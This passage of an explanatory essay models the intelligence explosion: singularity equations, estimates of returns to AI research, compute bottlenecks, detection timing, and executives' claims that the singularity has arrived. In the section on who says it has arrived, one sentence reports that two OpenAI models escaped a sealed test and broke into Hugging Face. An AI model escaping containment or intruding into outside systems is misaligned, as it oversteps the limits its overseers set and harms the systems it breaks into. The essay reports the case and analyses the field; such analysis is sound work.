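To get a date, we also need today's pace. Chan and colleagues assume that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months, which is a growth rate, g, of 0.154 a month.

In the standard equation, the current doubling time (how long a doubling would take if growth stayed at its present rate) falls in a straight line. With e = 0.39 it falls by 0.27 months, or about eight days, every month. It starts at 4.5 months, so it reaches zero after about 17 months. In general, the end date is

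T = 1/(e · g)

and progress is m times as fast as at the start once a fraction 1 − 1/m of T has passed. In the example, progress is twice as fast after 8 months, ten times as fast after 15 and a hundred times as fast after 16½. By the fifteenth month the software is about 370 times as good as at the start, and all the remaining progress, up to infinity, has to fit into the last seven weeks.

Chan and colleagues also arrive at a figure of 17 months, but theirs is the time until progress is a little more than ten times as fast. The results differ because they take "doubling every 4.5 months" to mean that the first doubling lasts the full 4.5 months. In the calculation above, 4.5 months is the doubling time at the first instant, and because growth speeds up straight away, the first doubling finishes in just under four months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026)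 works out both readings. The end date is 19 months away on Chan and colleagues' reading and 16.65 months away on the one used above.

Small changes in r move it much further. In the next table, g stays at 0.154 a month and β at 1.01, and times are in months from the start.

| r | Progress ten times as fast | Software a thousand times as good | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.386 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
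| 1.2 | 29 | 24 | 32 |
| 1.05 | 116 | 38 | 129 |
| 1 | Never | 45 | Never |
| 0.9 | Never | 65 | Never |

The end date moves from less than three years away at r = 1.2 to more than ten years away at r = 1.05, a difference in r that no existing measurement could detect. At r = 1 there is no end date. The time until software is a thousand times as good as today's (third column) changes far less. It is 38 months if r is 1.05 and 45 months if r is 1, although only the first case ends in a singularity. Even at r = 0.9, where progress slows, it is less than five and a half years.

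The date of the singularity is therefore a poor substitute for the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. That interval depends on how many doublings superintelligence requires, which the equation does not specify. If ten doublings are enough, the interval is short even if r is only slightly above 1. If it takes fifty, the interval is nine years when r is 1.05 and seventeen months when r is 1.386.

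T is also measured from the moment AI does all the research, so converting it to a calendar date requires a forecast of that moment. The example assumes that progress starts at today's pace. If replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones immediately made progress five times as fast, T would shrink from 17 months to a little over three.

### Does faster than exponential mean infinite?

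The form of the equation matters as much as the numbers in it. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that an exponent on A just above 1 moves the singularity far into the future but doesn't remove it. He also found that multiplying A by its logarithm, instead of raising it to a power, does remove the singularity, even though growth is still much faster than exponential. Multiplying A by the square of its logarithm produces a singularity again.

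Ord rediscovered this case in August 2026 and explains when a singularity occurs. The time to reach any level of A is the sum of the times for the small steps leading to it, and a singularity occurs if that sum stays finite however high A goes. In the standard equation with e above zero, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total is finite, like Solomonoff's four years. If dA/dt = A·log(A), the doublings take roughly 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on of the first one's time. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to stay finite.

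Growth without a singularity can be so fast that people living through it would notice little practical difference from growth with one. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. Ten doublings then take about 13 months, compared with about 18 under the standard equation with e = 0.39 and the same first doubling. The standard equation reaches infinity in month 19. By then, the process without a singularity has doubled about 38 times, an improvement of more than 200 billion-fold.

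Ord thinks such growth could arise naturally. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each achieves slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to log(A). Their total output is then proportional to A·log(A). Kurzweil had offered the same reasoning in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. He preferred this equation because he couldn't see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

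In the standard equation, r above 1 guarantees a singularity. If that equation is not assumed, no measurement over a limited period can show whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on how A grows beyond the period measured. Ord therefore counts a measured r above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion.

### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

A much older curve shows how this can go wrong. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, *Science*, 1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population over some two thousand years, and argued that the population was heading for infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve has the same form as the equation for AI, with people in place of software and an e of about 1 (Willms, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*), so each doubling of the population takes about half as long as the previous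 one.

The paper was partly a joke. The date was Heinz von Foerster's birthday, and UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), a profile of his laboratory at the University of Illinois, calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". But in the 1970s and 1980s the curve was closer to the true population than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). From about 1993 the population fell below the curve, partly because people were having fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. When the date arrived last month, the population was a little over eight billion.

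The curve fitted two thousand years of data and then predicted well for three decades, but nothing in it indicated when it would fail. The data on AI research cover a far shorter period.

Falling birth rates explain why the curve failed when it did, but it would have failed eventually because even if people have more children, those children take years to grow up and have their own. From the middle of 2025, the population would have had to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy.

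### How long one round takes

Ord's main result applies the same idea to AI. Recursive self-improvement also happens in rounds, and Ord calls the length of one round the "generation time". The standard equation leaves it out because it assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately.

A smooth curve describes some feedback loops well enough, even though they grow in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for example, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. A round of AI development can take months or years, which is long enough for the steps to change the answer.

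If every round takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, however large the improvements. Only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that a singularity requires two things:

1. The rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.
2. The improvements, added together, grow without limit.

Neither can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose the rounds shrink to a half, a third and a quarter of the first one's length and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Even with gains that large, there is no singularity, because the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of the first one's time, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. A then reaches infinity at a definite date. The outcome depends almost entirely on how fast the rounds shrink.

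Solomonoff's sum passes the test because each round takes half as long as the one before. If no round can take less than three months, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, and then 3 months each. At the end of year four, when the original model gives infinite speed, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are 512 times as fast, and they continue to improve sixteenfold a year, which is steady exponential growth with no end date.

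Some floor of this kind seems very likely. According to Ord, a loop in AI development can take decades for a new way of printing chips, months for a better training method, or seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the whole and probably stop producing gains unless the rest improves too. Chan and colleagues say today's longest training runs last three months or more.

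Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different model, in which each improvement starts to help with research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity. With r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a millionfold improvement becomes a trillionfold one in that time. This growth is also far faster than exponential.

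A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't prove that growth will reach infinity by a particular date. Ord points out that a measure of AI capability could grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and continue that pattern indefinitely without ever reaching infinity. An observer who applied the standard equation to those figures might still calculate an end date. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which outsiders can't work out from test scores.

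### Singularities that come from the measure

A quantity can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening, as with Hutter's rescaled chess scores. An AI system that makes a mistake on one task in a hundred averages about a hundred tasks between mistakes. If it stops making mistakes, that figure becomes infinite, although its accuracy has risen only from 99 to 100 percent.

Physicists have met this problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre stayed in the theory whatever coordinates they used.

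Ord warns that METR's "time horizon", a popular measure of AI progress, is of the first kind. It is the length of task, in hours of human work, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. It could go to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at the sort of computer work in METR's tests. Such a system might still be poor at learning from experience or at having original ideas, and a better one might do the same work with far less computing power. So a graph of time horizons heading to infinity in 2028 would not be a forecast of superintelligence in 2028.

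Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so measured by the odds, their improvement has been exponential. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, however, so does its logarithm, so an observer who isn't sure which to use can look for a singularity in either.

### The phases of an explosion

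If generation time has a floor and intelligence has a ceiling, Ord expects progress to pass through four phases:

1. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at their pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work, and each round gets shorter. Growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. If each still improves AI by about the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machines.
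4. The improvements run out, and progress levels off.

The standard equation describes only the second phase. It could describe that phase very well and still be wrong about the end date, because the third phase begins before that date. In this picture, how much AI improves depends on where the ceiling is, and Ord lists several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Progress might stop well below that, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. It might also stop because of a flaw in the AI that started the process, in which case two explosions could end at different levels.

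Ord gives no dates for the phases. Estimating them would require knowing how short a round can become and how much each round adds, and no one has measured either during automated research.

### When discoveries come at random

The models described so far treat progress as regular, but real discoveries come at irregular times. In October 2026, Li and colleagues worked out how this irregularity affects the date. In their model, the wait for the next discovery is random, like the wait for the next click of a Geiger counter. Each discovery improves the software by a fixed percentage, and better software shortens the average wait by just enough to match the standard equation.

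Chance doesn't change whether there is a singularity. If r is above 1 it is certain to come, and if r is 1 or less it never does. But instead of one date, there is a range of possible dates, and its width depends on the size of the discoveries. These are the figures for e = 0.39 and a starting growth rate of 0.154 a month:

| Gain from each discovery | Average date | 90 percent range | Chance within a year |
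|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | Almost none |
| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7 percent |
| Twofold | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14 percent |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20 percent |

Lucky and unlucky waits cancel out over hundreds of small discoveries, but if there are only a few big ones, a single long wait at the start can delay everything by a year or more. AI research seems to be the mixture that Clark described, mostly small steps with an occasional big idea. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given average date and starting pace, the date is most predictable when all discoveries are the same size, so this mixture makes it harder to predict.

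The forecast also doesn't become more precise relative to the time left as the date approaches, although its range narrows in days. After each discovery, the process is the same as before but faster, so the time left always has the same spread relative to its average. When each discovery doubles the quality of the software, the time left is between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current doubling time, with 90 percent probability. That means 10 to 32 months if software is doubling every 4.5 months, and two to seven weeks if it is doubling every week.

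In this model, a government that needs a year to put a safeguard in place and wants to be 95 percent sure of finishing in time has to start while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late at the start.

These results assume that r is known, but uncertainty about r matters more than luck. For one of the three fields, the 90 percent range for r runs from about 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues convert that range into a spread of end dates, as an illustration rather than a forecast. In this illustration, there is a 74 percent chance that r is above 1 and a singularity occurs. If it does, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. Even then, the average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 produce waits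 so long that they outweigh all the others. Getting an "expected date" from such a model therefore requires a further assumption that rules those values out.

### How soon could anyone tell?

Li and colleagues also ask when an observer could distinguish the start of an explosion from steady growth. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer sees every discovery the moment it happens, knows the starting pace exactly, and knows how much each discovery would speed up the next if an explosion were under way. The observer must then decide which is happening, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either case.

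| Gain from each discovery | Discoveries needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twofold | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | About 8 days |

If progress consists of many small steps, an observer can recognize an intelligence explosion while most of the time is still left, but if it consists of a few large ones, only when the explosion is almost over. If each discovery doubles the quality of software, progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start when the observer can first be confident.

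Early acceleration is hard to detect because it is slight. If the wait for each discovery is on average 1 percent shorter than the one before, random variation in the first few waits hides the difference from steady growth. The evidence builds up slowly at first and then quickly, roughly as the cube of the number of discoveries. If the acceleration per discovery is half as strong, an observer needs about 1.6 times as many discoveries to notice it.

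Real observers see papers, product releases and test scores instead of discoveries. They don't know the starting pace exactly, and companies keep many of the improvements secret. They also don't know how strong the acceleration would be. Without a known minimum strength, no fixed number of discoveries can guarantee an answer, because a weak enough acceleration looks just like none. But observers can look at things the model leaves out, such as how much of the research AI is doing and whether a chip shortage is holding it back.

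## What could make the interval long, and how strong is the evidence?

After AI takes over AI research, superintelligence could still be years away because new ideas get harder to find, experiments need scarce computing power, some research tasks are hard to automate, and some steps take a fixed amount of time. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reviewed the evidence on each of these limits in September 2026. They concluded that AI could overcome all four, but they called the evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Their estimate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half accounts only for new ideas getting harder to find.

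### Ideas that get harder to find

Companies and governments have had to employ more and more researchers to keep progress in computer chips, farming and drug development at the same rate. AI research shows the same pattern. Whether automated research could overcome this growing difficulty depends on the returns to research effort, r. Each doubling of research effort eventually multiplies software quality by 2^r, and progress speeds up only if r is above 1.

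Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error). They measured research effort by the number of papers in each field, and software quality by how far the computing power needed for a given performance had fallen. If the number of papers doubled three times while quality doubled four times, r would be about 1.3.

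The central estimates for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 percent range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The ranges for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38, so their data are also compatible with progress that fades.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort because it misses engineers who train models without publishing, as well as ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", a design feature that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had limited data on software quality. They had only one average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace.

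Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from that growth. The true r would then be lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better use of tools, and including them would raise the estimates.

Ho and Whitfill also collected figures on OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training tripled each year. They weight computing power at two-thirds and staff at one-third, roughly the share of the research budget that goes to each. These figures put r at about 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure leaves out university research, which OpenAI draws on. Ho and Whitfill think university research has grown more slowly, so including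 it would raise r again.

A deeper problem with all these estimates is that economists developed the equation behind r for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply that number by thousands. It would also change the researchers, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. If a more intelligent AI is worth far more than many copies of an older one, r understates the strength of the loop.

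### Scarce computing power

Researchers need chips to test ideas for better training methods. If AI supplied millions of new researchers overnight, they would have to share the chips that a few thousand people use now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of models it released.

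Whether a shortage of chips would stop an explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Careful thought might, for example, let a researcher learn from one well-chosen test what would otherwise take ten. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, adding researchers without adding chips eventually stops helping.

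Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies can easily replace staff with chips, they should buy many more chips per employee when chips become cheaper relative to salaries. Chips did become cheaper, and the companies bought many more of them. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which means thinking and computing power can easily replace each other.

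Whitfill and Wu then got the opposite answer by changing one assumption. Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, even though chips became cheaper. The elasticity in this second model is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

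Better algorithms don't solve the problem in the second model. They allow more experiments on the same chips, but they also increase the effective size of the largest AI models, and experiments have to grow to match. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have set it off on their own, which they find implausible.

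The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research computing for most companies and years, so they set it at one-third of training computing throughout, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that implies research used nine times as much computing as training, rather than one-third as much, although the two sources may define research differently.

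The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the two estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill also consider the case in between, an elasticity of exactly 1. More researchers then always help, but only in proportion to labour's share of the research budget, which is about a third. The r that matters for an explosion is therefore about a third of the original estimate, so all the central estimates fall below 1.

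The effect on the interval is very large. The next table shows how long software quality takes to double ten times, which is about a thousandfold improvement. Every row except the last uses Chan and colleagues' values for β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) and for the time to the first doubling (4.5 months).

| Assumption | r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the paper-based estimates, no shortage of chips | 1.39 | 18 months |
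| Estimate from OpenAI's inputs, no shortage of chips | 0.96 | A little over 4 years |
| Paper-based average, cut to a third because chips are scarce | 0.46 | About 35 years |
| The same, but progress starts ten times as fast | 0.46 | About 3½ years |

The last row is there because millions of AI researchers would speed up progress at the start, even with no new chips. In the in-between case, a thousand times as many researchers would supply ten times as much research effort. Progress would then slow with every doubling, but from a much higher starting speed. If r is below 1, the explosion can't sustain itself, but the interval could still be short.

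The same is true of stricter limits. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a common formula for combining labour and computing power. With an assumed elasticity of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast, so a decade of progress at today's pace would take four months. This ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity.

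Researchers might also get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If they could predict a large model's behaviour from tests a thousandth of its size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and that AI might find better ways to do so. But a single improvement would give only a one-time boost, so the explosion would continue in Whitfill and Wu's second model only if predictions from small tests kept improving.

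Some discoveries might not show up in small tests at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one example. In an extreme case, AI capability would stop rising once training runs stopped growing, however good the algorithms became, because the best methods would need larger machines than anyone has.

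### Faster at what?

Data shortages could also make the interval long, by letting AI advance quickly in some fields but not in others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have partly replaced this text by having models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. This works well for mathematics and programming, but in biology, finding the answer may take a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

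Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. An intelligence explosion needs only narrow capabilities to keep going, so it could be under way while superintelligence in the usual broad sense is still far off.

Progress could also come in short spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total would fall only by half. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed. Six months of accelerating AI progress might be one of these spurts.

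Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a narrow explosion might become a broad one. An AI trying only to improve its test scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either would help in fields where data are scarce.

### Tasks that resist automation

Tasks that only people can do limit the speed of automated research, but the share of such tasks may keep shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better AI: each chip does more research, and a smaller share of tasks requires people.

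The second effect could sustain an explosion even if AI never automated everything. Suppose every research project needs the same mix of tasks, and people still do 10 percent of them. If AI automates half of those remaining tasks, the same people can serve twice as many projects. If each doubling of AI quality halves the human share, research effort doubles whenever AI quality does, just as it would under full automation. The model covers only the limit set by human labor and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

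Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Their conclusion comes from a model, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam compares OpenAI's records of its own research with METR's coding tests and concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the tests suggest. In OpenAI's records, its models succeeded without help on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded on 80 percent of tasks of about 15 minutes, and the figure for July alone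 was similar. In METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent success rate on tasks of three hours.

Unaided research requires many such tasks in a row. If each succeeds 86 percent of the time and the failures are independent, a chain of twenty succeeds only 5 percent of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic if an AI can notice its mistakes and try again. Naam also acknowledges that OpenAI's research tasks and METR's coding tests are different kinds of work. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that an AI with a three-hour score on a coding test can do three hours of research alone.

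### Steps that take a fixed time

The longest training runs take three months or more, and a more intelligent researcher can't shorten a run just by thinking harder. Ord proved that growth can't become infinite by a definite date if each round of improvement has a minimum length, but superintelligence doesn't require infinite growth. The minimum limits how many rounds fit into a year but doesn't limit how much each one adds. Suppose superintelligence requires ten doublings of software quality and each round takes three months. The interval is then two and a half years if each round brings one doubling, or a year if each brings three.

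Developers could also improve an existing model repeatedly with further training, which takes less time than training a new one from scratch. More efficient training would let a new model reach a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues consider both possibilities but don't know how much time either could save, and they found no direct evidence on how much slow steps would hold back progress.

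Taken literally, the standard growth equation implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill reject this because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits how much even a huge research effort can achieve at once. Trammell's model is more realistic but harder to estimate from the available data.

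### Help from chips and the wider economy

So far, only better software has fed back into research. If a shortage of chips slows the software loop, AI might still help design more chips and pay for them. Davidson and colleagues model this as a network in which progress in one research field makes other fields more productive, and higher economic output finances more research.

Several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips raises the amount that field gains each month by 0.6 percent and the amount the other gains by 0.5 percent. For growth to accelerate, a 1 percent improvement has to raise the monthly gain by more than 1 percent. Neither field can do this alone, but if both improve by 1 percent, each field's monthly gain rises by 1.1 percent, which is enough.

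In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent trends in AI progress, growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years when AI does all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other research fields. That is several times longer than the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' software-only calculation, but the simulation relies less on software improving itself.

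The wider loop is slower because its steps are physical and political. New chip factories take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also cite the argument that AI companies could run out of money for ever larger investments if productivity in the rest of the economy rises too slowly to pay for them.

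### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI is to *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress would continue to speed up without any more staff or chips. This is necessary for a software-driven explosion. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
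- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the extra capability that comes from more efficient software

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the first quantity is about 1. The third is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. A doubling of efficiency adds about four and a half points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

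They then compared this threshold with experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. Studies from the time of the earlier model had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold of 15 percent. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

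The gap depends on uncertain inputs. Chan and colleagues assume that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows more than sixfold a year rather than threefold. That figure lowers the threshold to about 9 percent, which matches Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the actual gain. Other corrections would widen the gap. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort implies a lower return to research and therefore a higher threshold.

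Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than two times stronger on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Much of this difference could come from different beliefs about how much AI helps. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop five to ten times too weak corresponds to a gain in research productivity of only about 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points. That is far below Anthropic's fourfold figure, but close to the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

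Lifland and colleagues' November estimate, that AI makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, is also much closer to Naam's range. If AI raised research effort by the same factor over the same 16 points, the average gain was a little over 3 percent per point, so the loop would have to be four to five times stronger.

### The assumptions that divide them

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If nearly all of a 1.7-fold speed-up came with the last five points, each of those points added about 11 percent, compared with an average of 3 percent over all 16. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Naam bases his argument on the loop's strength as estimated from current data, while people who expect a short interval assume the loop will keep getting stronger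 as AI takes over more of the research.

The newest figures are too weak to show which is right. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the new model is less than about five points ahead of the old one. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff put little effort into their answers, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

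The two sides also draw different conclusions from diminishing returns. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarizes Naam's argument that each increase in AI capability should produce a smaller speed-up and that progress will need exponentially more money and computing power. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Both findings are compatible with an explosion, since Chan and colleagues' calculation also assumes that ideas get harder to find. The two sides disagree about whether research effort would grow fast enough to outweigh that difficulty.

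People also disagree about how much AI research resembles mathematics. Naam expects superintelligence in fields where a computer can check every answer, and thinks it already exists in games and is emerging in formal mathematics. He doubts that it would spread to everything else without a major conceptual breakthrough. Dwarkesh Patel, in a passage that Smith quotes, compares AI research to mathematics much as Christiano does, saying that both have many improvements that people have missed and that can be found with persistence and skill.

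Each of them is probably right about a different part of the work. An AI can quickly check whether a program runs faster on the same chip, then try again thousands of times. To find out whether a new design makes the largest models better at unfamiliar problems, it may have to spend a long time training a large model. If most of the remaining progress comes from small, quick tests, computing power and training time matter much less, and Patel's comparison holds. But even a large number of brilliant AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips if that progress depends on large training runs.

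METR looked for obstacles to AI progress during its 11 weeks of research at Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but has no confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, Mowshowitz notes.

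More data might not bring the two sides together. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The groups started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each could fit the same evidence into its own view. If AI wrote nearly all of a company's code and progress rose only modestly, one group could conclude that the last human tasks would soon be automated, and the other that those tasks had always been the hard part.

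## Has it begun, and what do the measurements show?

On July 25, 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". By the standards of the narrow claim, he was wrong, because AI had not passed human intelligence in all areas, people still decided what AI research to do, and superintelligence did not exist. It is less clear whether the loop has started, because AI already does much of the labour of AI research and some companies' models are improving faster than before.

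### Who says it has arrived?

In January 2026, Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). That forecast covers when AI will pass human intelligence, but not whether AI will then build better AI. In July he went further, writing "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances (Fortune, 2026). Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that his evidence included AI systems that had solved open mathematical problems and hacked into outside computers. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both feats show how capable AI has become, but neither involved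 an AI designing a better AI.

Altman had said something similar a year earlier, in a blog post quoted by The Debrief. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. Since he thought superintelligence was still to be built, he seems to mean that a process leading to it is under way. That is difficult to test, because an intelligence explosion can begin in the same way as progress that later stalls.

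Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that in May he placed humanity at the "foothills of the singularity", a prediction that it is near. If he is right, all four parts of the narrow claim could still lie in the future.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. He also complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Altman's blog post never defines the term. The complaint about definitions is stronger, since a person with a motive to exaggerate may still be right. The sceptics have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for AI, called talk of the singularity "made up", and he also opposes the slowdown in AI development that OpenAI and Google DeepMind support, according to The Indian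 Express.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, told Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* that he doesn't think the singularity has arrived. He defines it broadly, as the point where AI is so capable, and advancing so fast, that it transforms civilisation in ways people can't control or predict. He thinks recursive self-improvement is the most likely route to it. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, writing for the University of Sydney (2026), object that AI can't yet make itself smarter. They appeal to Vinge for a "precise meaning" of the term, but his essay uses it in several senses. Their objection is about recursive self-improvement, so measurements of AI research can test it.

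### Ahead in mathematics, behind in freelance work

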